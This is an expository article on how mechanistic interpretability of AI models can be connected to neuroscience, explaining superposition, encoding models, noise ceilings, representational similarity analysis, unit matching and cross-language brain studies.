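# Linking Mechanistic Interpretability of AI Models to the Neuroscience of Human Cognition

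## What do the two fields study, and why connect them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies which properties of the input a trained neural network represents, and which internal steps turn that input into an output. Cognitive neuroscience studies similar questions about the brain, such as how nerve tissue produces the ability to follow a sentence or recognise a face. The fields have borrowed from each other for decades. They now also share a puzzle, because the activity inside networks trained only on text or images predicts recordings of people's brain activity as they read, listen and look, and nobody can yet explain in detail why. Researchers call the strength of this match "brain alignment". This is a purely statistical measure, unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI systems act on human values.

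### Inside a language model

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and their basic training task is to predict the next piece of text from the text so far.

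Given the sentence "The baseball player swung the bat", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. This initial vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence, so it carries information about both the animal and the sport. The model's layers then move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and information from "baseball" may remove the animal-related part of the vector at "bat". After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at "bat" into a probability for every token that could come next.

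Interpretability researchers think of the vector at each position as a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. For layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

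where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units that works on each token separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads running side by side. For a given token, each head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. The head then copies material from those tokens in proportion. A head that gave "baseball" a large weight at the position of "bat" could add something sporting to the stream there.

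Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split it into what each component contributed, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of study. But the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are units feeding into it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and a single MLP block typically has four times as many units. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many units have fed into the stream as it has dimensions to hold their output.

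### What brain recordings measure

No recording of the human brain gives nearly this much access. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood, which changes when nearby neurons become active. It covers the whole brain at a resolution of a few millimetres, according to the review *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*. Each measurement covers a small box of tissue called a voxel. Keller and Eisenmann give a typical size of 27 cubic millimetres, so each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The blood response peaks four to five seconds after the neurons fire, according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*, and by then a listener has heard about ten more words.

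Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the skull. They track activity millisecond by millisecond, but one EEG electrode sums activity over about ten square centimetres, and MEG is less precise for sources deep in the brain. Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this trade-off. In electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons place them directly on the surface of the brain, which makes the signal precise in both space and time. Surgeons do this only for medical reasons, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, so there are few participants and each patient's illness determines where the electrodes go.

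Most comparisons with artificial networks involve two brain systems. The first is the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly on the left. Researchers find it by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read both kinds of material under six task conditions, and the comparison picked out the same voxels each time. The voxels' locations varied somewhat between people, so careful researchers locate the network in each person individually. The network responds to both spoken and written language, but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* reports from studies of patients that damage to the language network impairs language but leaves other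 abilities intact.

The second system, the ventral visual pathway, recognises objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head to the inferotemporal cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, those in the intermediate area V4 to the curvature of outlines, and those near the end of the pathway to complex shapes. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* adds that some late neurons respond to whole objects or faces, even when the object moves or changes size. Networks trained on images develop a similar progression. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. The resemblance is suggestive, though many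 systems that recognise objects would presumably have to start from edges.

### Explaining a model and finding its mechanism

Explainable AI (XAI) covers a broad range of methods for making a trained model's behaviour understandable. Many of these methods score parts of the input. A saliency map measures how much a classifier's output would change with a small change in each pixel, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. This shows which parts of the picture mattered, but not what the network did with them. The scores can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that some give results that barely depend on the model's weights. Other XAI methods examine the network's internals, for example by testing whether a layer's activations encode a concept that people can name. But a layer can contain information that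 the network does not use.

Barez and colleagues require mechanistic interpretability work to study a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Ablation removes a component, and activation patching replaces its activations with those from another input. If the output changes as predicted, the component plays a part in the computation. A test for a concept becomes mechanistic when researchers alter the activations that carry the concept and check the effect.

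A case that Keller and Eisenmann describe shows the difference. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Scoring the input words might well single out the obvious ones, "Dallas" and "capital". By tracing how internal features feed into one another, the researchers found that the model first got from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. The intermediate step, Texas, appears in neither the question nor the answer. A chain of connected components like this is called a circuit. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want more work of this second kind because, they argue, mainstream XAI explains AI systems piece by piece and never shows how a trained system works as a whole.

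### Why single units are hard to read

One way to study how a network works is to describe what each of its units responds to. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used one language model, GPT-4, to write such descriptions for the units of an older one, GPT-2. Keller and Eisenmann report that the descriptions closely fitted more than a thousand units but failed for the vast majority. One reason for the failures is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection.

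The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature $i$ as a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations, so that a layer's state is the sum $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

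They demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to fit five invented features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. In the pentagon, no single unit stands for any one feature, so the features can't be identified by reading the units separately.

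It is still a hypothesis that the same thing happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) produced such units in networks with enough room for every feature.

Neuroscientists independently found mixed units, which they describe as having mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work on the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons respond to combinations of several task variables. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that dopamine neurons also encode both how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out. Ba calls this superposition, but the mixing in the prefrontal cortex is only loosely similar. Superposition squeezes many features into too few dimensions. The prefrontal cortex mixes task variables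 non-linearly, and *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes nearly the opposite benefit, which is that the variables are spread over many dimensions so that a simple readout can pick out complicated combinations. Both kinds of mixing make it hard to interpret units one at a time, but a method that undoes superposition may not undo non-linear mixing. fMRI adds another layer of mixing because each voxel combines signals from many neurons, so it would respond to many things even if each neuron responded to only one.

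### Where a shared mechanism would lie

What could it mean for a network and a brain to work in the same way when they are made of such different materials? Most answers go back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal, and follows steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or silicon.

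Claims about language models fall into the same three categories. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match" is an algorithmic claim. "These units encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim about implementation.

Brains and computer chips do not share an implementation, and two systems can perform the same computation by different mechanisms. For example, a cash register that works in decimal and one that works in binary print identical totals, and anyone could predict one's display perfectly from the other's. So a shared mechanism would have to lie at the algorithmic level, with the same kinds of representation transformed by the same steps. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a proposal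 for joining the two fields, therefore sets out to find "shared algorithmic structure".

In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) reserves the word "mechanism" for an algorithm together with the physical parts that carry it out. The algorithm must be the one the brain actually uses, not just one it could use. By that standard, an algorithm found in a language model is only a candidate until someone finds the neural parts that run it. Much of cognitive neuroscience also falls short of this standard. If we knew which region handles syntax, and even that stimulating it disrupts syntax, we would know where to look for a mechanism but not what the mechanism is.

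### One black box predicting another

Connecting the two fields became pressing when studies showed that a language model's activations can predict brain responses to language. *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021) gave GPT-2 the same stories that people had heard in a scanner and fitted a regression from the activations of its eighth layer to each voxel. The regression then predicted responses in data that had not been used to fit it. An earlier comparison, described in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), covered 43 models and three sets of recordings. The best model was GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. In one of the three datasets, it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance, meaning the variance not due to noise.

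The network behind that result has about 1.5 billion weights that nobody can read, so it is a poor explanation of the dataset, even though the result, taken at face value, would leave nothing there to explain. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) made this objection: "Merely demonstrating a correlation between two black boxes is clearly not sufficient." Seven years later, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) still start from the same criticism in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. Van Bree illustrates the problem with a speedometer, whose pointer predicts a car's speed extremely well but does nothing to make the car move.

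Each field has been taking up the other's traditional aim. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, observes that neuroscience traditionally looked for causes but now puts much of its effort into prediction. Its examples are Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural recordings, and foundation models trained on large amounts of neural data. Machine learning traditionally focused on prediction but has taken up causal explanation through mechanistic interpretability. Some tools have also moved between the fields. According to Keller and Eisenmann, linear probes, which test what information a layer's activations contain, are essentially the same method that neuroscientists had long applied to patterns of voxels.

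The main reason to connect the fields is that artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. In a network, a researcher can record every activation, change any of them, and run the same sentence a thousand times. No instrument could do this in a person, and no ethics board would allow it. So it makes sense to look for the mechanism in the network first, then go to the brain with a specific hypothesis rather than a correlation.

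The Transmitter gives two reasons to be less hopeful about the first step. The number of interventions needed to fully work out a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of units, and researchers have found interventions that seem to locate a function in a part of the network that is not responsible for it. A trained network may well require fewer interventions than the worst case, since researchers did find the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The false localisations are a bigger problem for this programme, because a neuroscientist who looked for a wrongly located mechanism in brain scans could still find voxels that correlate with it.

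## How is a network compared with a brain recording?

Most studies use an encoding model, a regression that predicts a brain recording from features of the stimulus or from a network's activations. Some instead check whether the network and the brain treat the same stimuli as similar, and a few try to pair single units of the network with single recording sites. All of these methods give a person and a network the same stimulus and produce a score. But the methods define a match differently, so a network can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

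### From a story to a score

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) describes a typical encoding pipeline and applies it to 150 recordings of people listening to stories in a scanner. For each word in a story's transcript, GPT-2 processes that word together with the text before it, and the pipeline saves one layer's activations at the last token. The smallest version of GPT-2 produces 768 numbers per word.

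Researchers then align the words and the scans in time. A scanner typically takes a second or two to record the whole brain, so they combine the features of all the words that fall within one scan. The simplest way to allow for the slow blood response is to pair each scan with the words from a few seconds earlier. The preprint of a 21-language study, described below, used a shift of six seconds, according to a public review in *Open reviews* (2025). Other researchers give the regression several copies of the features, each with a different delay, and the fit determines how much weight each delay gets.

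The regression runs separately for each voxel. It looks for a set of weights $w$ that turns the features at scan $t$, written $x_t$, into something close to the voxel's response, $y_t$. A ten-minute story with a scan every 1.5 seconds yields only 400 scans, and there are 768 weights to find. With that much freedom, ordinary regression could reproduce all 400 responses exactly, noise included, and still predict the next scan badly. Ridge regression therefore adds a penalty for large weights:

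$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \sum_t \left(y_t - x_t^{\top} w\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trial and error within the training data. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tried 19 values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{9}$ on brain recordings of people watching short videos.

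The score comes from held-out data, which play no part in fitting the weights or choosing $\lambda$. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) tests its regressions on entire stories that were not in the training set. This is sensible because successive scans are very similar. If researchers hold out a single scan, the scans just before and after it are still in the training data, and a regression can do well by exploiting the similarity. *Open reviews* raises this problem about the choice of $\lambda$ in the 21-language preprint and suggests leaving out longer segments. The score for each voxel is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured responses. Many papers call it the brain score.

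### How high could the score go?

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Researchers often estimate it from other people's brain recordings. If a voxel's response rises and falls similarly in everyone who heard the story, that shared part of the response must be predictable from the story. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) fitted a model of the response that people share and scored it by correlation on held-out sentences.

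Dividing the raw score by the ceiling gives a normalised score. A raw correlation of 0.30 under a ceiling of 0.50 becomes 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The model then explains 36% of the explainable variance, not 60%, because variance explained is the square of the correlation (0.09 out of a possible 0.25). Papers report both kinds of figure, and the correlation is the higher one for any normalised score between 0 and 1.

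The ceiling depends on how researchers estimate it. Suppose the story accounts for half the variance in each of two people's recordings, in the same way for both, and the rest is noise. Their recordings will then correlate at 0.50. But a noiseless model that captured the story's effect perfectly would correlate with either recording at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, because only the recording is noisy. Dividing the raw score of 0.30 by a ceiling of 0.71 gives 0.42.

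Whether a model has "reached the ceiling" depends on how the ceiling is calculated. Höfling and colleagues computed two reference scores from their ten participants, one by comparing people in pairs and the other by comparing each person with the average of the other nine. The second score was substantially higher. With regression, their best vision models equalled or beat the pairwise score in almost every visual region, but they may not have captured everything that could be predicted, because one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's.

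A ceiling also measures only how reproducible a signal is. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) makes this point about recordings of vowels, where a measurement error that recurs every time does not change the ceiling. The same problem affects brain scans. If all the listeners held their breath at the same tense moment in a story, the resulting change in their blood oxygen would count as signal.

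### What the network adds to simpler features

A network's activations carry a good deal of simple information, such as how fast the words are coming. A high score might come from that alone. Variance partitioning tests this by fitting one regression with only the simple features, known as controls, and another with the controls and the network's features together. The difference is the network's unique share:

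$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{controls + network}} - R^2_{\text{controls}}$$

Suppose the controls alone explain 0.05 of the variance in a voxel, the network's features alone explain 0.07, and the two sets together explain 0.08. The network's unique share is then 0.03. Either set could account for the remaining 0.04 of the network's 0.07, and the method cannot determine which one does. A study that reported only the 0.07 would make the network's unique share look more than twice as large as it is.

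Rahimi and colleagues used the sound spectrum, loudness and word rate as controls. They set negative correlations to zero and then squared the correlations to get explained variance. Otherwise, a prediction that rose whenever the voxel's signal fell would have counted as a success. The explained variance is unique to the network only relative to the controls included, and a badly measured control will leave some of its variance for the network to explain.

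### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without a regression. Researchers take a set of stimuli and measure how differently the network responds to each pair of them. They do the same for a brain region, then correlate the two lists of differences. Khaous and Wisniewski write this as

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho\left(\mathrm{vec}\,\mathrm{RDM}_X,\; \mathrm{vec}\,\mathrm{RDM}_Y\right)$$

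where each RDM, or representational dissimilarity matrix, is the table of differences between all pairs of stimuli, "vec" lists each pair once, and $\rho$ is a correlation, usually of ranks. Nobody has to work out which unit corresponds to which voxel, because the comparison uses only relations between stimuli.

A toy network with two units receives four pictures: a mouse, an elephant, a spoon and a lorry. One unit outputs 1 for animals and 0 for objects. The other outputs 1 for large things and 0 for small ones. Two imaginary brain regions each have two recording sites. Region A carries the same two signals as the network, but the animal signal is ten times as strong. In region B, one site responds to the sum of the two signals and the other to their difference, scaled so that the distances between the pictures match those in the network. The distances between the responses are as follows.

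| Pair | Network | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and elephant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spoon and lorry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse and spoon | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Elephant and lorry | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Mouse and lorry | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Elephant and spoon | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |

RSA gives region B a perfect score. Region A scores 0.50 when RSA correlates the distances themselves, and 0.87 when it correlates their ranks. All three systems contain exactly the same information: whether the thing is an animal, and whether it is large. Region A scores lower because it represents these two features in different proportions.

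A regression would give both regions a perfect score, because it can multiply the animal signal by ten to predict region A, and add or subtract the two signals to predict region B. This freedom is the main complaint against regression. A property that barely affects the network's activity can receive a large weight and account for most of the prediction. The score also doesn't fall if the network represents many things that the brain does not, since the regression can give those a weight near zero. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that a network can predict the brain well even when the brain predicts the network badly.

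RSA has the opposite problem, because the largest differences between stimuli can decide the result. If half the sentences in an experiment were about food and half about politics, a model and a brain region might both separate the two topics, have nothing else in common, and still score well. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) checks for this by removing the few directions along which the responses vary most and running RSA again. RSA can also fail to distinguish models when there are few stimuli. Five categories make only ten pairs, which can be ranked in a limited number of ways. In the vowel data of Khaous and Wisniewski, four different models got exactly the same score with five categories.

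Some studies combine the methods. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses regression for its main results and checks them with two forms of RSA: the plain version, and one that fits the network's features to the voxels before comparing similarities. It also reports centred kernel alignment (CKA), which machine learning researchers often prefer. The Transmitter notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measures would be.

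RSA and CKA fit no parameters to the data, so researchers can usually skip held-out data, but they need it if they have trained the network on the scans. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes language models trained to make their representations of 627 sentences more similar in arrangement to people's fMRI responses to those sentences. CKA rose from 0.095 to 0.337, but it was measured on the same 627 sentences, so the rise shows only that the training worked on the sentences it used.

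### Matching units one by one

Unit matching is stricter about the parts of the two systems. In its simplest form, both systems have the same number of units, and researchers look for the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest average correlation. A brain recording rarely has as many sites as a network has units, however, so Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, use soft matching, which lets a unit divide its weight among several partners:

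$$\text{score} = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ in one system and unit $j$ in the other, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight on that pair. The weights cannot be negative, and they sum to $1/N_a$ for each of the $N_a$ units in the first system and to $1/N_b$ for each of the $N_b$ units in the second.

With two network units and three recording sites, each unit's weights sum to 1/2 and each site's weights sum to 1/3. In one example, unit 1 correlates at 0.6 with site 1, unit 2 correlates at 0.6 with site 3, both correlate at 0.3 with site 2, and the other correlations are zero. The best solution gives each unit a weight of 1/3 on its 0.6 site and 1/6 on site 2. Multiplying each weight by its correlation and adding the results gives a score of 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.5. When there are as many units as sites, soft matching reduces to one-to-one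 matching.

In the toy example, unit matching gives region A a perfect score because correlation does not depend on how strong a signal is. Region B scores only 0.71 because each of its sites blends the two signals, and no single unit in the network has that blend. The score therefore depends on the axes, meaning which combinations of features individual units represent. Superposition can also lower the score, since two networks may pack the same features into their units differently.

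Whether that dependence is a fault depends on the claim. Someone who thinks that particular neurons do the same job as particular units should want a measure that detects when they don't. The case for matching individual units is much weaker with fMRI. A voxel mixes many neurons, and the scanner's grid sets its boundaries, so there is little reason to expect a single network unit to correspond to it.

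### Which model looks most like a brain?

Brain-Score, the public ranking of models, began with still images and the ventral visual pathway and later added language regions. By 2024 it combined 51 metrics (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*). Some use neural recordings from primates and others compare behaviour, including patterns of errors. A model's overall rank therefore depends on which metrics are included and how they are weighted. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, dispute the inference behind the neural metrics, that a model which predicts brain activity well also resembles the brain. They reanalysed recordings from the inferotemporal cortex to see which visual features drove the predictions, and concluded that predicting this area's activity well is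 not a good measure of resembling it.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single metric can capture everything about a brain's representations. It proposes that, whatever the metric, a model should resemble a brain as closely as one person's brain resembles another's. Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI from ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The best models met the standard in almost every region when compared using regression, as described above, but with RSA the models showed no such sign of having reached the human level.

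The same model family, V-JEPA 2, a set of networks trained on video without labels, came first on both measures. But for most regions, several other models scored within the best model's margin of error. The leaders included models with very different designs and training.

Höfling and colleagues added another test to distinguish the top-scoring models. A model of V1 should match V1 best, V2 somewhat less well, and later areas less still, in the same proportions as another person's V1 does. These patterns across regions were highly consistent from one person to the next. No model reproduced them as well as a human brain did, and the V-JEPA models fell behind, with low scores for most regions. Under regression, they had predicted V1 and the higher areas about equally well. That is useful for prediction, but a true model of V1 should match the higher areas less well, because they respond to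 features that V1 has not yet computed.

Earlier studies had also given mixed answers on whether better networks are more brain-like, though many researchers expected them to be. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites two studies that used RSA. In one, neither network size nor architecture significantly improved the match to people's similarity judgements. In the other, more complex models matched human neural activity less well.

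Part of the explanation may be that flexible measures blur differences between models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well each measure could tell families of networks apart. Soft matching did better than Procrustes alignment, which can rotate one system onto the other but not stretch it, and Procrustes did better than regression. This fits the toy example, where regression could not distinguish either region from the network. However, the test compared networks only with other networks, and a measure that distinguishes them well is not necessarily good at recognising a brain-like one.

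Khaous and Wisniewski think the argument over measures has distracted people from the larger problem of choosing what to compare. They tested 27 ways of representing speech, from trained networks to simple sound analysis, on vowels from 15 languages. Their data contain no brain recordings, but phoneticians know from acoustics how the vowels should be arranged, and brain data have no such reference. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as untrained networks, which ranked at the bottom. Among the 16 trained networks and sound analyses, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64.

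The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the size of the differences. Trained networks led simple sound analysis by 0.0545 in English, but two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would on average have reported leads 0.146 apart. Reporting each network at its best layer, against a baseline that had only one, accounted for 46% of the network's lead. Brain studies commonly report the best layer too, though Höfling and colleagues chose it on their training data and scored it on the test data, so chance results on the test data could not affect the choice. The vowel figures may not apply directly to brains, but a small lead in brain score, on one set of stimuli and one measure, is weak evidence about which network is closer to the brain.

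### Moving to new people and new languages

Researchers usually fit an encoding model separately for each person, then test it on further recordings from that person, in the same language and often with the same kind of story. A stricter test keeps the fitted weights fixed and changes the person, the stimuli or the language. Because the regression isn't refitted to the new case, any success must come from something the old and new cases share.

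The largest test of this kind for language, published in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026, covers speakers of 21 languages. Encoding models had previously existed for only a handful of languages, including English, French and Chinese, according to the MIT report *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026). The study relies on multilingual language models, which process many languages in one network and tend to produce similar activations for sentences that mean the same thing. This provides a common set of features for languages such as Korean and Spanish.

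*Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, an earlier conference abstract by de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), used activations from 20 multilingual models to predict brain responses. The first part used existing scans of people listening to a short passage in their native language, across 12 languages. The predicted response was that of the left-hemisphere language network, averaged over its voxels and over participants. The researchers first trained and tested within each language, then trained on all the languages but one and tested on the one left out. Predictions were better than chance in both cases, even when the left-out language belonged to a different family from the others.

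In the second, harder part, de Varda and colleagues scanned speakers of nine more languages as they listened to passages. They predicted the listeners' brain responses with regressions trained on other data, including existing English datasets in which people had read single sentences or listened to longer stories. The predictions worked even when the regression had been trained on reading and the new participants were listening.

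Meaning is probably what carries over. Transfer was strongest for the models that gave the most similar activations to translations of the same sentence. Word length and word frequency did not explain the transfer, and the researchers found no evidence that similarity in grammar or sound did. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a different design. Native speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, and regressions trained on listeners of one language predicted the brain activity of listeners of another.

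The review of de Varda and colleagues' 2025 preprint in *Open reviews* calls the results compelling overall but raises several problems, though the published version may have addressed some of them. Testing on a new language also meant testing on new people, which made the test harder than the one within a language. But the regressions for new languages had much more training data, which made it easier. The scores within and across languages are therefore not directly comparable, although success on the new languages is still meaningful.

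Other choices may have tilted the results towards what languages share. The researchers used English sentences to locate each person's language network, whatever their native language, which could favour voxels that respond to both. They also left out participants whose responses did not correlate with those of the other one or two people who had heard the same language. The reviewer suspected that this removed about two-thirds of the original languages or participants. Because the researchers averaged the whole network into one response over time, that analysis cannot show whether the transfer holds in every part of it. The match was also nearly as strong in the corresponding areas of the right hemisphere, which scored 0.34, against 0.35 on the left.

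A shared code for meaning is still plausible. But fixed weights can carry over from Spanish to Korean whenever brains and models represent the same meanings, even if the brain computes them in steps quite unlike a transformer's.

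## Which interpretability methods have been proposed as links?

The review *Linguistics and human brain* describes the match between language models and the brain as still largely correlational. Both systems may simply be sensitive to the same statistics of language, so the review recommends causal analysis and dissection of the models. Several groups have proposed ways to do this, some by extending interpretability methods towards the brain and others by applying the methods and warnings of neuroscience to artificial networks. Nearly all of these proposals are position papers or surveys rather than experiments.

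### From input scores to human explanations

The broadest proposal is *XAI2Brain* (June 2026). It surveys explanation methods, moving from the importance of inputs to concepts, internal mechanisms and explanations designed around how people reason. Its central claim is that these methods could link a network's internal representations, human understanding and neuroscience.

"Brain–AI alignment" has an unusually broad meaning here, covering correspondences between representations, correspondences between mechanisms, and the fit between an AI system and its user. A system could give a doctor explanations that are easy to follow without working anything like the doctor's brain, so a good fit with the user would not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

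*XAI2Brain* repeatedly disclaims biological equivalence and limits its analogies to function and information. It is a narrative perspective with no brain data, and the performance figures it reproduces are for classifying photographs. It also uses the word "mechanistic" loosely. One of its main examples is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a network's layers, from the output to the input, to produce a heatmap over the input. This method does not alter the network, so it does not meet Barez and colleagues' requirement that mechanistic work support its causal claims with interventions.

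Some of the analogies are also weaker than they look. *XAI2Brain* compares saliency maps, which mark regions of the picture a network is given, with brain imaging such as fMRI, which marks the brain areas that become active during a task. The network's equivalent of an fMRI map would be a map of its active units, and the brain's equivalent of a saliency map would show which parts of the picture drove a given neuron.

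### From a mechanism to the brain, and back

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes two specific pathways. In the Mechanism-to-Brain pathway, researchers extract a mechanism from a model and turn it into a hypothesis about how neurons might carry out the same computation. In the Brain-to-Mechanism pathway, they start with an observed match between a model and a brain, then look for the model components that could be performing a similar computation. Existing studies can illustrate both pathways.

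*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) is an example of the first. It studies induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model pick up patterns from its prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the name "Ada". An induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

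The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a psychological theory of human recall, has a similar structure. In this theory, remembering an item brings back the context in which the person learned it, which then cues other items learned around the same time. This would explain why people who have just recalled the fifth word on a list tend to recall the sixth next. Ji-An and colleagues found that attention heads resembling this theory often emerge in the intermediate and late layers of language models, with biases qualitatively like those of human memory. Ablating these heads suggested that they help language models learn from their prompts.

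So far, this links a mechanism in a network to a psychological theory. To link the mechanism to the brain, researchers would have to derive a prediction about brain recordings. One possible prediction is that when an item recurs, activity in a memory region should resemble the activity when it first appeared, most strongly when the person goes on to recall the item's neighbour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this last step is necessary because a model may use computations that differ from those that generated its training data. A mechanism found in the model is therefore only a source of hypotheses about anything else.

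The Brain-to-Mechanism pathway can start from an unexpected match between a model and the brain. For example, language models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex, including regions that process low-level features of speech. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes how her group traced this match to word length. Words with more letters usually contain more speech sounds, so information about a written word's length could stand in for information about its sound. When the researchers located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

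The search succeeded, but it found a confound. The model represented letters and the cortex tracked sounds, and letters and sounds are correlated in natural language. Toneva adds that the group caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less well understood region, nobody would have known that the match was suspicious or which property to remove.

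The framework tries to reduce such mistakes by making the pathways constrain each other. When the model and the brain data disagree, researchers revise both their account of the model and their hypothesis about the brain. The framework treats networks as "computational model organisms", a comparison Toneva also uses. Like a fruit fly, a pretrained model is a complex system that no neuroscientist designed to test a theory, so researchers have to find out how it works before they can use it to learn about people. Toneva also proposes "brain-tuning", which means training a model further so that its representations fit brain recordings of people listening to stories or watching films. Researchers could then study how the tuned model works to find new hypotheses. The comparison has a weakness, because transformers and the human cortex lack the common ancestry that gives biologists some reason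 to expect flies, mice and people to share mechanisms.

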